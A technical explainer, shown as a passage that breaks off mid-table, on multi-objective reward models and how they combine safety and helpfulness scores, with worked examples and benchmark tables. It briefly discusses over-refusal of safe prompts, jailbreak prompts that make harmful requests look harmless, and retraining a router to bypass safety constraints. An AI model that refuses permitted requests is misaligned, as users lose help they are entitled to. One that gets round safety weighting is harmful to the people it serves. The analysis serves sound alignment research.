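Ratings are also much more convenient than preference labels for a safety check that must accept or reject a single answer. The regression model's scores usually stay within the 0 to 4 range of the ratings, so a developer can discard every answer below 2. The best Bradley-Terry model's scores on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to about 2.7, and a developer can't set such a threshold on them.

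### Training one score and several scores together

Preference labels are far more plentiful than careful ratings on several axes. To use both, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, proposed SMORM, a reward model with two sets of outputs on one trainable backbone. One head gives an overall score, r_S, and the others give a score r_k for each axis k. The loss adds the two familiar losses:

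loss = average of −log σ(r_S(chosen) − r_S(rejected)) + average of the sum over k of (r_k − rating k)²

The first average is over preference pairs and the second over rated answers. The two datasets can contain different prompts and answers. Users can rank answers by the overall score, the mean of the axis scores, or a combination of both.

Zhang and colleagues prove two theorems about this method. The first gives a lower limit for the mean axis score, r_M, of any answer:

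r_M ≥ c × r_S − ε

Here c and ε are constants, and c is positive if the axis ratings, taken together, tend to rise with the overall preference. In that case, a high overall score guarantees a minimum average quality across the axes, although the guarantee is weak if ε is large. By the second theorem, joint training with enough data gives more accurate scores than training either part alone, because both kinds of label carry information about the same backbone. This reasoning depends on one setting of the backbone suiting both.

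The first theorem would not protect safety in a case like the poisons pair, because it limits the average, which can be high even when one rating is very low. In the earlier table of invented ratings, the answer that complied with a dangerous request averaged 3.8 out of 5 despite a safety rating of 1. The required correlation also applies to the axes taken together, so safety can fall as the overall preference rises if the other axes rise enough.

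Zhang and colleagues tested whether the overall score works on data unlike the training data. They trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large preference collection, and on HelpSteer2's ratings. They then tested it on HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and on MT-Bench, which covers general conversation.

| Method | HHH-Alignment, 400,000 pairs | MT-Bench, 400,000 pairs | HHH-Alignment, 40,000 pairs | MT-Bench, 40,000 pairs |
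| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary single score | 73.4 | 71.2 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| Ensemble of three single-score models | 76.8 | 73.7 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| GRM, which adds a text-generation loss | 79.6 | 73.4 | 75.1 | 72.8 |
| SMORM, overall score | 83.2 | 73.4 | 77.4 | 73.0 |

SMORM's advantage is clear on HHH-Alignment and very small or absent on MT-Bench. Another test used reward models to pick the best of up to 405 answers to prompts unlike the training data. Averaging the scores of two separately trained models, one that gives a single score and one that scores each axis, gave worse results than the single-score model alone. SMORM did better than both. The separate multi-score model was too weak to help, which supports using a shared backbone when ratings are scarce.

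Joint training helped the axis heads even more. A Mistral 7B model trained on HelpSteer2's ratings and 40,000 preference pairs scored 79.9 on RewardBench using the mean of its axis heads, compared with 66.0 after training on the ratings alone. Its score on the safety section rose from 54.3 to 83.6, even though HelpSteer2 has no safety axis. The preference pairs must have changed the backbone so that the heads for qualities such as helpfulness and coherence score safer answers higher.

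Joint training that lowers a dangerous answer's score improves the ranking, but it blurs what each head measures. If the low score comes from a "helpfulness" head, a user can no longer tell whether the answer was unhelpful or unsafe. Preference labels that favor the less safe answer could have the opposite effect, raising the heads' scores for dangerous answers through the shared backbone. A developer who wants to use the heads for auditing as well as ranking should therefore test each one separately after joint training.

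### What a frozen backbone allows

If the backbone produces identical features for two answers, each linear head gives both answers the same score. Even when the features contain the relevant information, a weighted sum of them may be unable to combine it correctly.

Suppose the backbone has one feature u that is 1 for a dangerous request and 0 otherwise, and another feature v that is 1 if the answer complies and 0 if it refuses. An answer is unsafe only if both are 1. If all four combinations are equally common, the best linear fit is

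safety score = 1.25 − 0.5u − 0.5v

| Request and answer | True label | Linear score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless request, refusal | 1 | 1.25 |
| Harmless request, compliance | 1 | 0.75 |
| Dangerous request, refusal | 1 | 0.75 |
| Dangerous request, compliance | 0 | 0.25 |

The head correctly gives the dangerous answer the lowest score, but it also scores a refusal above a good cake recipe. If it had been trained only on dangerous requests, it would have learned 1 − v and given the recipe a score of 0. A backbone that already had a feature for "complies with a dangerous request" would avoid the problem. Large networks probably have a similar feature, but it may be incomplete. A more flexible head can combine features itself. *IntelliAsk* uses small Transformer networks that read the last 50 tokens of the output, and reports better results than with simpler heads.

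Training the backbone lets it learn new features. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with 400,000 pairs, an ordinary single-score model scored 73.4 on HHH-Alignment with a trained backbone and 66.4 with a frozen one. However, the frozen backbone was a general chat model, whereas ArmoRM's had already been trained as a reward model.

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) provide a closer comparison in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*. They built their model, URM, from the same reward model as ArmoRM, but trained the whole network on HelpSteer2's ratings. The RewardBench average rose from 84.4 to 88.3 with ordinary heads, and to 89.9 with heads that predict a range of ratings instead of one number. ArmoRM reached 90.4 with a frozen backbone, but it used about 30 times as many rated examples and a gating network. On the safety section, URM reached 88.2 and ArmoRM 90.5. URM had no safety ratings, so its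 lower score isn't evidence against training the backbone.

Besides saving compute, freezing the backbone prevents a small dataset from damaging features that other heads use, and it lets developers add a new head without changing the existing ones. The decision to freeze should depend on whether the backbone's features already distinguish what the new head is meant to measure, which developers can test.

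### Probing the backbone with MRMBench

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) built the MRMBench benchmark in *Probing Preference Representations*. They freeze a reward model, replace its output layer with a new linear classifier, or probe, and train the probe to predict ratings from the model's features. If the probe does well on new examples, the features contain the relevant information in a form that a linear head can use.

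The benchmark covers six dimensions. Harmlessness labels come from PKU-SafeRLHF, and labels for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity come from HelpSteer. The easy version has two classes for each dimension, such as harmful and harmless. The hard version has three, with a middle class such as "minorly harmful". Each probe is trained on roughly 10,000 to 15,000 answers and tested on about 1,000.

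The table gives accuracy on the easy version for the reward model that supplied ArmoRM's backbone, ArmoRM, URM, and the chat model from which all three descend. The last column is for RM-Gemma-2B, a small reward model whose scores may be what a probe would get by always guessing the most common class.

| Dimension | Llama-3 8B chat model | ArmoRM's source model | ArmoRM | URM | RM-Gemma-2B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
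| Harmlessness | 77.1 | 83.2 | 83.2 | 85.0 | 54.5 |
| Helpfulness | 63.2 | 66.0 | 67.5 | 75.3 | 71.7 |
| Correctness | 61.8 | 69.8 | 69.8 | 77.2 | 74.5 |
| Coherence | 62.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 72.4 | 72.5 |
| Complexity | 87.6 | 90.8 | 90.7 | 90.9 | 90.9 |
| Verbosity | 78.3 | 79.5 | 79.3 | 82.2 | 82.2 |

Another weak model, trained on HH-RLHF, has almost exactly the same six scores as RM-Gemma-2B. Two unrelated models would be unlikely to match so closely unless their probes' predictions did not depend on the answers. If so, ArmoRM's 90.7 for complexity is no better than a constant guess, and only its harmlessness score is clearly better. That is encouraging for safety, because it means a linear head can extract a good deal of information about harm from ArmoRM's features. Most of that information was already in the chat model before any reward-model training.

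URM also scores above the apparent guessing level on helpfulness and correctness. On the hard version, it averages 68.4 across the six dimensions, compared with 64.0 for ArmoRM. This suggests that training the backbone on ratings helps the model make useful distinctions, although URM was trained on HelpSteer2, which closely resembles the HelpSteer data used in five of the six probes.

Huo and colleagues also trained ten reward models and used each to train a chat model. They found correlations above 0.8 between probe accuracy and the chat models' performance on every dimension. The reward models differed only in how much preference data they were trained on and which of two base models they used. More data could improve both probe accuracy and chat performance without one causing the other, so the correlations may be lower among reward models built in different ways.

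### Whether a head measures what its name says

MRMBench tests a reward model's backbone, not the heads whose scores users see. On the hard version, ArmoRM and its source model have identical scores on all six dimensions, including 81.4 for harmlessness, although ArmoRM has 19 named heads and the source model gives a single score. This is expected because the probes replace the heads and the two models have the same backbone. The results therefore don't show how well ArmoRM's own safety head uses the information about harm, and we can't tell from its 45.2% agreement with UltraFeedback's labels either.

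Each head is named after a dataset column, but training rewards it for using anything that predicts the scores in that column. A safety head may therefore partly measure brevity, and an honesty head will partly measure fluency if GPT-4 tends to rate fluent answers as more honest.

Correlated ratings cause a related problem. Suppose two heads learn from ratings r_1 and r_2 of the same answers, and f is the list of features. Linear regression gives each head the weights

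w_k = (average of f fᵀ)⁻¹ × (average of f r_k)

Subtracting one head from the other gives

w_1 − w_2 = (average of f fᵀ)⁻¹ × (average of f (r_1 − r_2))

The heads can therefore differ only to the extent that the features predict the difference between the ratings. HelpSteer2's helpfulness and correctness ratings have a correlation of 0.94. If both ratings vary equally, the variance of their difference is only 2 × (1 − 0.94) = 0.12 times the variance of either one. Part of that variance is rater error, so two heads trained on these ratings will rank responses in nearly the same order.

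Lou and colleagues treat URM's axes as independent, arguing that multi-attribute models separate them. This assumption applies only to variation in the scores for a given answer, so two axes can still be correlated across answers. But it would fail if raters scored a favored answer generously on every axis, as the clinicians may have done. URM measures uncertainty by summing the separate variances, and that sum would then understate how uncertain the total score is.

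A developer can test whether a head measures the objective it is named for by comparing its scores with new ratings on that objective and on the others. An honesty head should track honesty ratings more closely than helpfulness ratings, at least on answers where the two differ. Scoring edited answers is a more direct test. Removing the dangerous step from a recipe for poison while keeping its length and tone should raise the safety score. Adding a polite opening should leave the score almost unchanged, and shortening a harmless cake recipe shouldn't raise it.

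## Combining the separate scores with weights and gating networks

To rank two answers, a developer has to combine each answer's scores into one number, using weights that set how much each score counts. Separate heads therefore postpone the trade-off between helpfulness and safety without removing it. Their advantage is that the weights are part of the model, where a developer can set them by hand, learn them from data or print them for a given prompt.

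### Fixed weights

The simplest method is a weighted sum with fixed weights, like the one that can turn ratings into labels. Suppose a reward model has two heads that score answers from 0 to 1, and a user asks for a poison. Answer A explains how to make one and scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety. Answer B declines, gives some general safety information, and scores 0.4 and 0.9. If safety has weight w and helpfulness has the rest, the totals are

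A: 0.9(1 − w) + 0.1w = 0.9 − 0.8w

B: 0.4(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.4 + 0.5w

B wins only if w exceeds 0.5/1.3, or about 0.385. In general, the threshold is a/(a + b), where a is A's lead on helpfulness and b is B's lead on safety.

Suppose another user asks a math question. The correct answer leads a wrong one by 0.1 on helpfulness, but the safety head, which was trained on conversations about harm, scores it 0.2 lower. That safety difference is noise, and the correct answer wins only if w is below 0.1/0.3, or about 0.333. No fixed weight ranks both pairs correctly. Wang and colleagues gave this as their reason for not using fixed weights in ArmoRM. Prompts that easily trigger unsafe answers need a large weight on safety, while the score for a math answer should depend mainly on the heads related to helpfulness.

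Using fixed weights also requires a way to choose them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, criticize earlier work, including NVIDIA's HelpSteer models, for searching for the best weights on the same benchmark used to test the model. Weights chosen this way may not work well outside that benchmark.

Even published weights can be hard to interpret when axes overlap, as helpfulness and correctness do in HelpSteer2. If correctness had a weight of zero, it would still affect the combined score through the helpfulness rating.

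### How ArmoRM sets its weights

ArmoRM replaces the fixed weights with a gating network that computes new ones for every prompt. The network takes as input the backbone's features at the last token of the prompt. The backbone processes text from left to right, so these features can't depend on the answer that follows. They also require no extra computation, because the backbone computes them anyway before it reaches the answer.

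The gate has three hidden layers of 1,024 units and produces one raw number, z, for each of the 19 heads. A softmax function turns these numbers into weights:

g_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_19))

Every weight is positive and together they add up to 1. All answers to the same prompt get the same 19 weights.

Before applying the weights, ArmoRM corrects the heads' scores for verbosity. Most of the heads tend to give longer-winded answers higher scores, and a sum with only positive weights would inherit that bias. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple of the verbosity head's score from each of the others:

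corrected r_i = r_i − λ_i × r_verbosity

Each λ_i is chosen so that the corrected score has no rank correlation with verbosity across the answers in UltraFeedback. The final score is the weighted sum of the corrected scores.

The correction can change which answer wins. Suppose that in the poison example A has a verbosity score of 0.8 and B has 0.2, and that λ is 0.3 for both heads. A then loses 0.24 on each head and B loses 0.06. A's lead on helpfulness shrinks from 0.5 to 0.32, and B's lead on safety grows from 0.8 to 0.98, so the safety weight B needs to win falls from 0.385 to 0.25. The correction would favor a brief refusal of a harmless request in the same way.

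How much to correct also depends on the data. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA report that the correlation between verbosity and helpfulness was 0.26 in HelpSteer but only 0.06 in HelpSteer2. Values of λ fitted to UltraFeedback may therefore correct too much or too little on other datasets.

To train the gate, the ArmoRM team froze the backbone and the heads and used ordinary preference pairs with a Bradley-Terry loss:

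loss = −log σ(β × (R(chosen) − R(rejected)))

R is the final score, and β is a scaling factor that training also adjusts. β is needed because the final scores lie close together. Without it, a full-point difference between two answers would give only a 73% predicted chance that annotators prefer the higher-scoring one. With β at its starting value of 100, a difference of 0.02 gives a predicted chance of 88%.

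The pairs, about a million in total, came from ten datasets. UltraFeedback supplied 340,000, a collection of language-model judgements called Prometheus 2 supplied 200,000, and HH-RLHF supplied 157,000. The rest included 93,000 pairs from Reddit, 80,000 pairs of mathematical solutions and a 30,000-pair version of PKU-SafeRLHF.

### In what sense the heads are experts

Wang and colleagues call this design a mixture of experts. In large language models, that term usually refers to blocks of a network that are trained together with a router, which sends each piece of text to only a few of them. ArmoRM's experts are its 19 linear heads, which all score every answer and are fully trained before the gate's training begins. Each head is an expert only in that it predicts one kind of rating, such as GPT-4's ratings for honesty.

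No rule makes the gate give a head more weight when its name fits the prompt. On the model's Hugging Face page, Wang and colleagues list the three largest coefficients by absolute value for the question "What are some synonyms for the word 'beautiful'?" Code complexity has the largest, at 0.199, followed by verbosity at −0.109 and instruction-following from UltraFeedback at 0.079.

The negative number comes from the verbosity correction, so the final coefficients can be negative and don't have to add up to 1. The weight on code complexity is surprisingly high, at almost four times an equal share of 1/19, for a question that has nothing to do with code. The gate's training rewards any combination that reproduces the preference labels, and on ordinary text the code-complexity head may happen to track something that annotators liked. A developer can inspect the weights but can't rely on the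 heads' names to explain them.

### Results on RewardBench

The table compares ArmoRM's 2024 RewardBench results with those of the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its backbone, two of NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 reward models, and GPT-4 Turbo acting as a judge.

| Reward model | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 |
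| Bradley-Terry source model, 8B | 83.6 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
| HelpSteer2 model, 340B | 89.3 | 95.8 | 87.1 | 91.5 | 93.7 |
| HelpSteer2 model, 70B | 86.3 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 84.2 | 95.3 | 74.3 | 87.2 | 86.9 |

ArmoRM nearly matched a model with over forty times as many parameters. Its biggest gains over its source model were on hard chat questions and reasoning, and the 80,000 pairs of mathematical solutions may account for some of the reasoning gain. The comparison doesn't include ArmoRM's heads with fixed weights, so it can't show how much of any gain came from the gate.

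These results are dated. ArmoRM ranked first on RewardBench when the model was released, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), which still includes it among the five models tested. But *HelpSteer3-Preference* had stopped using RewardBench by May 2025 because the benchmark contained artifacts that could bias the results and the best models scored above 95%. Its successor is much harder. The highest overall score that *RewardBench 2* (2025) lists for an existing model is 84.1, from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model.

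### Where the gate can fail

The gate doesn't use the answer, so it can't give safety more weight when a harmless-looking prompt gets a dangerous reply. Suppose a user asks how to get a bathroom clean, and one answer recommends mixing bleach with ammonia, which releases toxic gas. The gate might give safety a weight of 0.05 for a household question like this. Even if the safety head works perfectly and scores the dangerous answer 0.8 lower than a safe one, that lowers its total score by only 0.04. If helpfulness is the only other head and has a weight of 0.95, a lead of 0.05 on helpfulness is enough to make up for it. People who write jailbreak prompts create the same problem deliberately by making harmful requests look harmless.

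Letting the gate read the answer would fix this, but each answer would then get its own weights. Currently both answers get the same positive weights, so an answer that beats another on every corrected score also wins overall. Separate weights would remove that guarantee. The gate could make a poor answer win by shifting weight to whichever head scored it highly, and the model would become about as hard to interpret as one with a single score.

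The weighted sum also cannot make safety an absolute requirement. A softmax weight is always below 1, so a large enough lead on other objectives can outweigh a deficit on safety. With a safety weight of 0.6, well above the threshold in the poison example, an answer that trails by 0.5 on safety still wins if it leads by 0.9 on helpfulness, because the helpfulness lead adds 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and the safety deficit subtracts only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. A developer who wants a safety limit that helpfulness cannot override has to enforce it separately.

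The most important weakness for the problem of collapsed labels is that the gate learns from exactly such labels. UltraFeedback alone supplied about a third of its training pairs. To see what a label does to the weights, let d_i be the chosen answer's corrected score on head i minus the rejected answer's, and let D be the weighted average of these differences. Differentiating the loss shows that one training step changes the gate's raw output for head i in proportion to

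g_i × (d_i − D)

A head gains weight if its score margin for the chosen answer, d, is greater than the weighted average margin, D, and otherwise loses weight. In the poison pair, without the verbosity correction and with equal starting weights, choosing A gives a d of 0.5 for helpfulness and −0.8 for safety, so D is −0.15. The difference d − D is then +0.65 for helpfulness and −0.65 for safety, before each is multiplied by the head's weight. If the label marks B as chosen, the signs are reversed.

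When labels for such prompts conflict, the majority label determines the ranking. Suppose the gate is trained on many pairs like this one, with A chosen in 60% of them, and β stays at 100. The loss is lowest when the model predicts a 60% preference for A, which happens at a safety weight of about 0.382. If B is chosen in 60% of the pairs instead, the best weight is about 0.388. These nearly equal weights lie on opposite sides of the threshold, so the first ranks the poison recipe higher and the second ranks the refusal higher.

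The weights can therefore reintroduce a trade-off that the separate heads had kept out of the scores. How far this happened in ArmoRM is unclear. Its combined score agreed with far more of UltraFeedback's labels than its safety head did. Fitting the gate to those labels would be expected to have this effect, but the backbone was also trained on UltraFeedback, which could have contributed. ArmoRM's score of 92.2 on RewardBench's safety section also suggests that the gate gives enough weight to safety, or something correlated with it, on openly dangerous requests. HH-RLHF's harmlessness labels and PKU-SafeRLHF probably helped. The risk seems greater for prompts that resemble UltraFeedback's and whose danger is less obvious. Retraining the gate without UltraFeedback and comparing the safety weights on such prompts would settle the question. This would take little compute, since ArmoRM's gate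 needed only one GPU to train.

### Weighting safety rules by entropy

Li, Chen and colleagues set the weights without using preference labels at all. Their method, published in 2026 as *ENCORE*, combines ten heads that each score one safety rule, such as respecting privacy, preventing discrimination or promoting cybersecurity. They had the language model Llama-3 70B rate about 70,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF from 0 to 1 on every rule. They then calculated the entropy of each rule's ratings:

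H = −(sum of p log p over the rating values)

Here p is the share of answers that received a given value. Entropy is zero if every answer gets the same rating and highest if the ratings are spread evenly over all values. Rules with higher entropy were worse at identifying the answer that annotators chose. Across the ten rules, the correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.96 on PKU-SafeRLHF and −0.93 on the combined data. It was still −0.89 in a test with 20 rules and a smaller rating model.

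ENCORE therefore gives each rule a weight proportional to exp(−H/2). The table compares this weighting with other ways of combining the heads and with a single-score model trained on the same data. The numbers in parentheses are the number of test items.

| Method | Do Not Answer (136) | Dangerous requests (100) | Offensive requests (100) | XSTest, should refuse (154) | XSTest, should answer (250) | Safety average |
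| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single score | 80.8 | 98.0 | 100 | 100 | 60.0 | 82.7 |
| Equal weights | 79.4 | 98.0 | 100 | 98.0 | 70.4 | 85.5 |
| Gate like ArmoRM's | 77.2 | 97.0 | 100 | 98.0 | 73.6 | 86.0 |
| ENCORE | 91.9 | 98.0 | 100 | 98.1 | 72.4 | 88.5 |

The gate beats equal weights by only half a point, or about four test items. This is weak evidence against gates in general, because all ten heads measure safety, and prompts differ less in which safety rule matters than in whether safety matters at all. Almost all of ENCORE's advantage over equal weights comes from Do Not Answer, a set of questions a model should refuse, where ENCORE gets 17 more right. The paper also reports a gain with a second backbone, 83.1 against 77.7. But the five scores printed for ENCORE in that test are identical to those from a different experiment and average 87.3, not 83.1, so at least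 one number must be wrong.

A rule's ratings can have low entropy because the rule doesn't separate answers at all or because answers rarely break it. Suppose one rule gives every answer full marks, and another gives full marks to 99% of answers and zero to the 1% that contain, say, instructions for a cyberattack. Their entropies are 0 and about 0.06, so ENCORE gives them nearly the same weight, roughly three times that of a rule whose ratings are spread evenly over eleven values. The high weight on the first rule does little damage, because a constant rating adds the same amount to both answers in a comparison and never changes their ranking. Li, Chen and colleagues consider constant ratings unlikely, and suggest that where they occur, every answer may have satisfied the rule.

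A more serious problem is that ENCORE can penalize an accurate rule for having high entropy. Suppose a rule's ratings were spread evenly across the top half of the scale for chosen answers and the bottom half for rejected ones. The rule would be right every time, but ENCORE would give it the lowest weight because its entropy would be almost as high as possible. ENCORE's theorem that Bradley-Terry training gives high-entropy rules almost no weight doesn't cover this case, because it defines a maximally entropic rule as one that doesn't rate correct answers higher than incorrect ones. The theorem therefore assumes the link between high entropy and inaccuracy that it is meant to explain.

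A rule may also have high entropy because it seldom applies. One of the ten rules requires an answer to condemn violence, and its ratings were among the most spread out. It isn't clear what score a cake recipe should get on that rule, and a rating model that guesses will produce scattered scores. ENCORE then lowers the rule's weight on every prompt, including the few about violence where the rule would be useful.

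### Choosing rules for each pair

A rule that applies to only some prompts is a natural candidate for weights that change from one pair to the next. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, start with 100 safety rules and pick five for each pair of answers. Each rule gets a selection score:

|rating of A − rating of B| + γ × similarity between the rule and the prompt

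The first term is larger for rules on which the two answers differ more, since a rule that both satisfy doesn't help choose between them. The second makes irrelevant rules less likely to be selected, such as one on sexual harassment for a question about putting out a fire at work. Rating every answer on 100 rules is slow, so the team trained a small language model on 63,000 pairs to predict which five rules would have the highest selection scores. Llama-3 70B then rates both answers on those five, and the answer with the higher mean rating becomes the chosen one.

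Unlike ArmoRM's gate, this selection depends on the answers as well as the prompt. If one of two replies about cleaning a bathroom recommends a toxic mixture, their scores on the health rules should differ widely, and those rules should enter the calculation. But the selection happens during labeling. The final reward model, trained on 1,000 of these labels, outputs a single score, and a user can't look up which rules influenced that score.

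That model scored 95.1 on RewardBench's safety section, compared with 92.7 for the Skywork reward model it was trained from. Averaging all 100 rules gave 93.9, and picking five at random for each pair gave 93.3. As with ENCORE, most of the gain came from Do Not Answer, where accuracy rose from 77.2% to 91.2%. Accuracy fell from 96.4% to 93.2% on the XSTest requests that a model should answer.

The same shift appeared when the team relabeled pairs from HH-RLHF. With 5,000 pairs, the model trained on the new labels got 90.1% right on Do Not Answer, compared with 72.8% for the model trained on the human labels. On requests that should be answered, the new labels led to a lower score, 89.6% compared with 94.0%. The rules seem to have made the reward model favor refusals more in general. This is hard to see in the average because more of the test requests should be refused than answered.

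Picking the largest gaps also risks picking rating errors, since a wrong rating can produce a large gap. Among 100 noisy ratings, the most extreme differences will include a disproportionate share of errors. The relevance term gives some protection, but only against errors on rules that have little to do with the prompt.

ENCORE's heads also started from a Skywork model, apparently the same one or a close relative, but every version in the table above scores lower than 92.7. This is mainly because they wrongly score a refusal above an answer on more than a quarter of the requests that deserve an answer. ENCORE may be a better way to combine those heads and still judge safety no better than the model they came from.

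Both methods weigh safety rules against each other. Neither includes a head or rule for helpfulness, so they don't address how much safety should count when a more helpful answer is also more dangerous.

### Whether the weights explain a score

Even a correct weight tells only half of the story, because a head affects the ranking only if it scores the two answers differently. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routing Weights*, therefore measure what they call contribution contrast, which for each expert is

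weight × |score of the chosen answer − score of the rejected answer|

In the poison example with a safety weight of 0.3, safety contributes 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and helpfulness 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, so helpfulness decides the ranking. For the question about synonyms, code complexity could have the largest weight and still not affect the ranking if its head gave both answers the same score.

Wang, Mu and colleagues study a newer kind of mixture whose experts are unnamed linear heads. They train the experts and the gate, or router, together on preference labels, then use a language model to describe what each expert seems to do. In an earlier paper, *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026), the same group found that ordinary training gives such experts hardly any distinct roles. The router spread its weight almost evenly, and the experts mostly agreed.

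The group then added three terms to the training loss. The first encourages the router to concentrate its weight on a few experts for each prompt, the second encourages it to use all the experts across many prompts, and the third penalizes experts whose judgements are correlated. They tested the result on Reddit questions from four broad categories, such as cooking and fiction, without giving the model the categories. For each expert, they took the 50 prompts on which it had the most weight and measured the share that belonged to its main category. The average share rose from 60.8% with ordinary training to 84.8%. Overall accuracy fell from 72.9% to 70.2%, partly because the router didn't always pick the best expert for the two broadest categories.

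On Preference 700K, a large collection whose biggest part is UltraFeedback, the penalties lowered accuracy by only about one point. Judging by the router's weights, three of the 20 experts there specialized in harmful requests. But on the prompts where they had the most weight, these three were only 3.4 to 8.0 points more accurate than the average expert, compared with 32 points for an expert on competition mathematics. The router had learned to recognize harmful requests, but the three experts had learned little that the others hadn't about how to judge the answers.

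To describe how experts judge answers, *Beyond Routing Weights* uses the pairs with the highest contribution contrast instead of the prompts with the highest weights. On Reddit data, the expert and the whole model preferred the same answer in 93.4% of the pairs selected by contrast, compared with 77.9% of those selected by weight in the same model, so the contrast pairs are better examples of how an expert influences decisions. But removing the expert changed the model's choice in only 7.9% of the contrast pairs on Reddit and 1.3% on Preference 700K, so other experts usually supported the same answer.

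In the new descriptions for Preference 700K, one expert favors "detailed, structured explanations rather than refusals or deflections," and none of the 20 descriptions mentions a preference for safe answers or for refusing a dangerous request. The weights alone would not have shown this. A preference for safe answers or refusals may be spread over several experts, and each description is based on only ten pairs. But a developer who found that an expert favoring explanations over refusals had a large weight on dangerous requests would have good reason to read more of the pairs it decides.

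If experts have distinct roles, a developer can also change a model's priorities by adjusting the weights alone. The group froze the experts and retrained only the router on 50 examples of a new preference, such as one for humor or scientific rigor. Average accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the three penalties and by 9.6 points without them. ArmoRM gained 0.6 points, and its accuracy didn't change on five of the seven preferences. Its heads may not have measured anything relevant to humor, or the retraining may have been too weak to change its gate. The group warns that someone could use the same easy adjustment to adapt a reward model to an individual's preferences in a way that bypasses its safety constraints.

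## Training the language model on the result and checking its safety

A reward model can score safety and helpfulness separately, but the language model will still learn to trade one for the other if its training combines the scores again. The simplest way to train on several scores is to add them with fixed weights, but a safety weight large enough for dangerous requests can produce the wrong ranking of responses to harmless ones.

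### Thresholds and constraints

Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, used the safety reward as a threshold for the helpfulness reward instead of adding the two, according to *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Torr and colleagues, 2024). In its simplest form, such a rule gives an answer its safety score if that score is below the threshold, and its helpfulness score otherwise. With a threshold of 0.5, the detailed answer about poison from the earlier example (0.9 for helpfulness, 0.1 for safety) gets 0.1, and the cautious one (0.4 and 0.9) gets 0.4. Making the detailed answer more helpful wouldn't raise its score, because its safety score is below the threshold.

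The switch has weaknesses. It compares one answer's safety score with another's helpfulness score, so the two scales have to match. A curt refusal with a helpfulness score of 0.05 would lose to the poison recipe, which has a safety score of 0.1. False alarms from the safety scorer also lead to needless refusals. If it wrongly gives 0.15 to a good answer about "killing" a computer process, a polite refusal with a helpfulness score of 0.2 beats that answer. Above the threshold, the switch ignores differences in safety, so it treats a safety score of 0.51 the same as 0.99.

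*Safe RLHF* uses a constraint instead. It trains a reward model on helpfulness labels and a cost model on safety labels, with costs above zero for unsafe answers. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, write the objective of this family of methods as

maximize: average reward − β × (divergence from the reference model)

subject to: average cost ≤ limit

To enforce the limit, training subtracts λ times the cost from each answer's reward and adjusts the multiplier λ as it goes. A simple rule for the adjustment is

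new λ = max(0, λ + step size × (average cost − limit))

Suppose the detailed answer about poison has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and a refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −1. The detailed answer then scores 3 − 3λ higher than the refusal, which is 0.6 when λ is 0.8. With a cost limit of 0 and a step size of 0.5, if the policy's latest answers have an average cost of 0.6, λ rises to 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.1. The detailed answer then scores 0.3 lower than the refusal.

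This small change can reverse which answer is more likely. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that gives the two answers equally often, the best policy gives the detailed answer about 400 times as often as the refusal before the update, but the refusal about 20 times as often as the detailed answer after it. When the average cost drops below the limit, λ falls again and the detailed answer may return. Agnihotri (2025), whose thesis *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* develops alternatives to multiplier and penalty methods, writes that these methods often oscillate or enforce their constraints weakly.

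The limit also applies only to the average cost. If 99 answers have a cost of −1 and one catastrophic answer has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49 and the policy passes. λ changes during training, but at any moment it is the same for every prompt, unlike the weights from a gating network. A λ high enough for prompts about poisons also magnifies small errors in the cost assigned to a cake recipe.

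### SafeDPO

Kim and colleagues start from a stricter objective, in which unsafe answers must have zero probability. They give every unsafe answer a reward of minus infinity and leave the other rewards unchanged. The factor exp(r/β) in the best policy is then zero for unsafe answers, so only safe answers remain, and the more helpful of these become more likely.

Nobody can train on an infinite reward directly, but its effect on preference labels is that a safe answer always beats an unsafe one. SafeDPO therefore edits the labels and then runs ordinary DPO. It keeps the helpfulness label if the more helpful answer is safe, reverses it if only the less helpful answer is safe, and discards the pair if both are unsafe. This is very close to the "safe-first" rule in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*. SafeDPO needs only a helpfulness label for each pair and a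 safe/unsafe mark for each answer, with no reward model.

The method has an optional margin, Δ, that applies only when one answer is safe and the other isn't. The loss is −log σ(z − Δ), where z is the reward the policy implies for the safe answer minus the reward it implies for the unsafe one. When z is 2, ordinary DPO gives the gradient that separates the two answers a weight of 0.12, and a Δ of 5 raises that weight to 0.95. The margin doesn't change which policy is best in theory, since that policy already has an infinite gap between the two rewards, but in practice a Δ of 50 made the model less helpful.

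If pairs with two unsafe answers are discarded, the policy can't learn that a mild insult is better than a recipe for poison. The mathematics also depends on the reference model having some chance of giving a safe answer to every prompt. Kim and colleagues consider this a mild assumption, since a refusal is always possible.

They tested for needless refusals with XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones. Many of the safe prompts only sound dangerous, such as a question about killing someone in a video game. GPT-5.1 judged the answers. All the models in the table were trained on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a smaller release of PKU-SafeRLHF.

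| Method | Harmless answers to unsafe prompts | Full or partial refusals of safe prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 14.5% | 0% |
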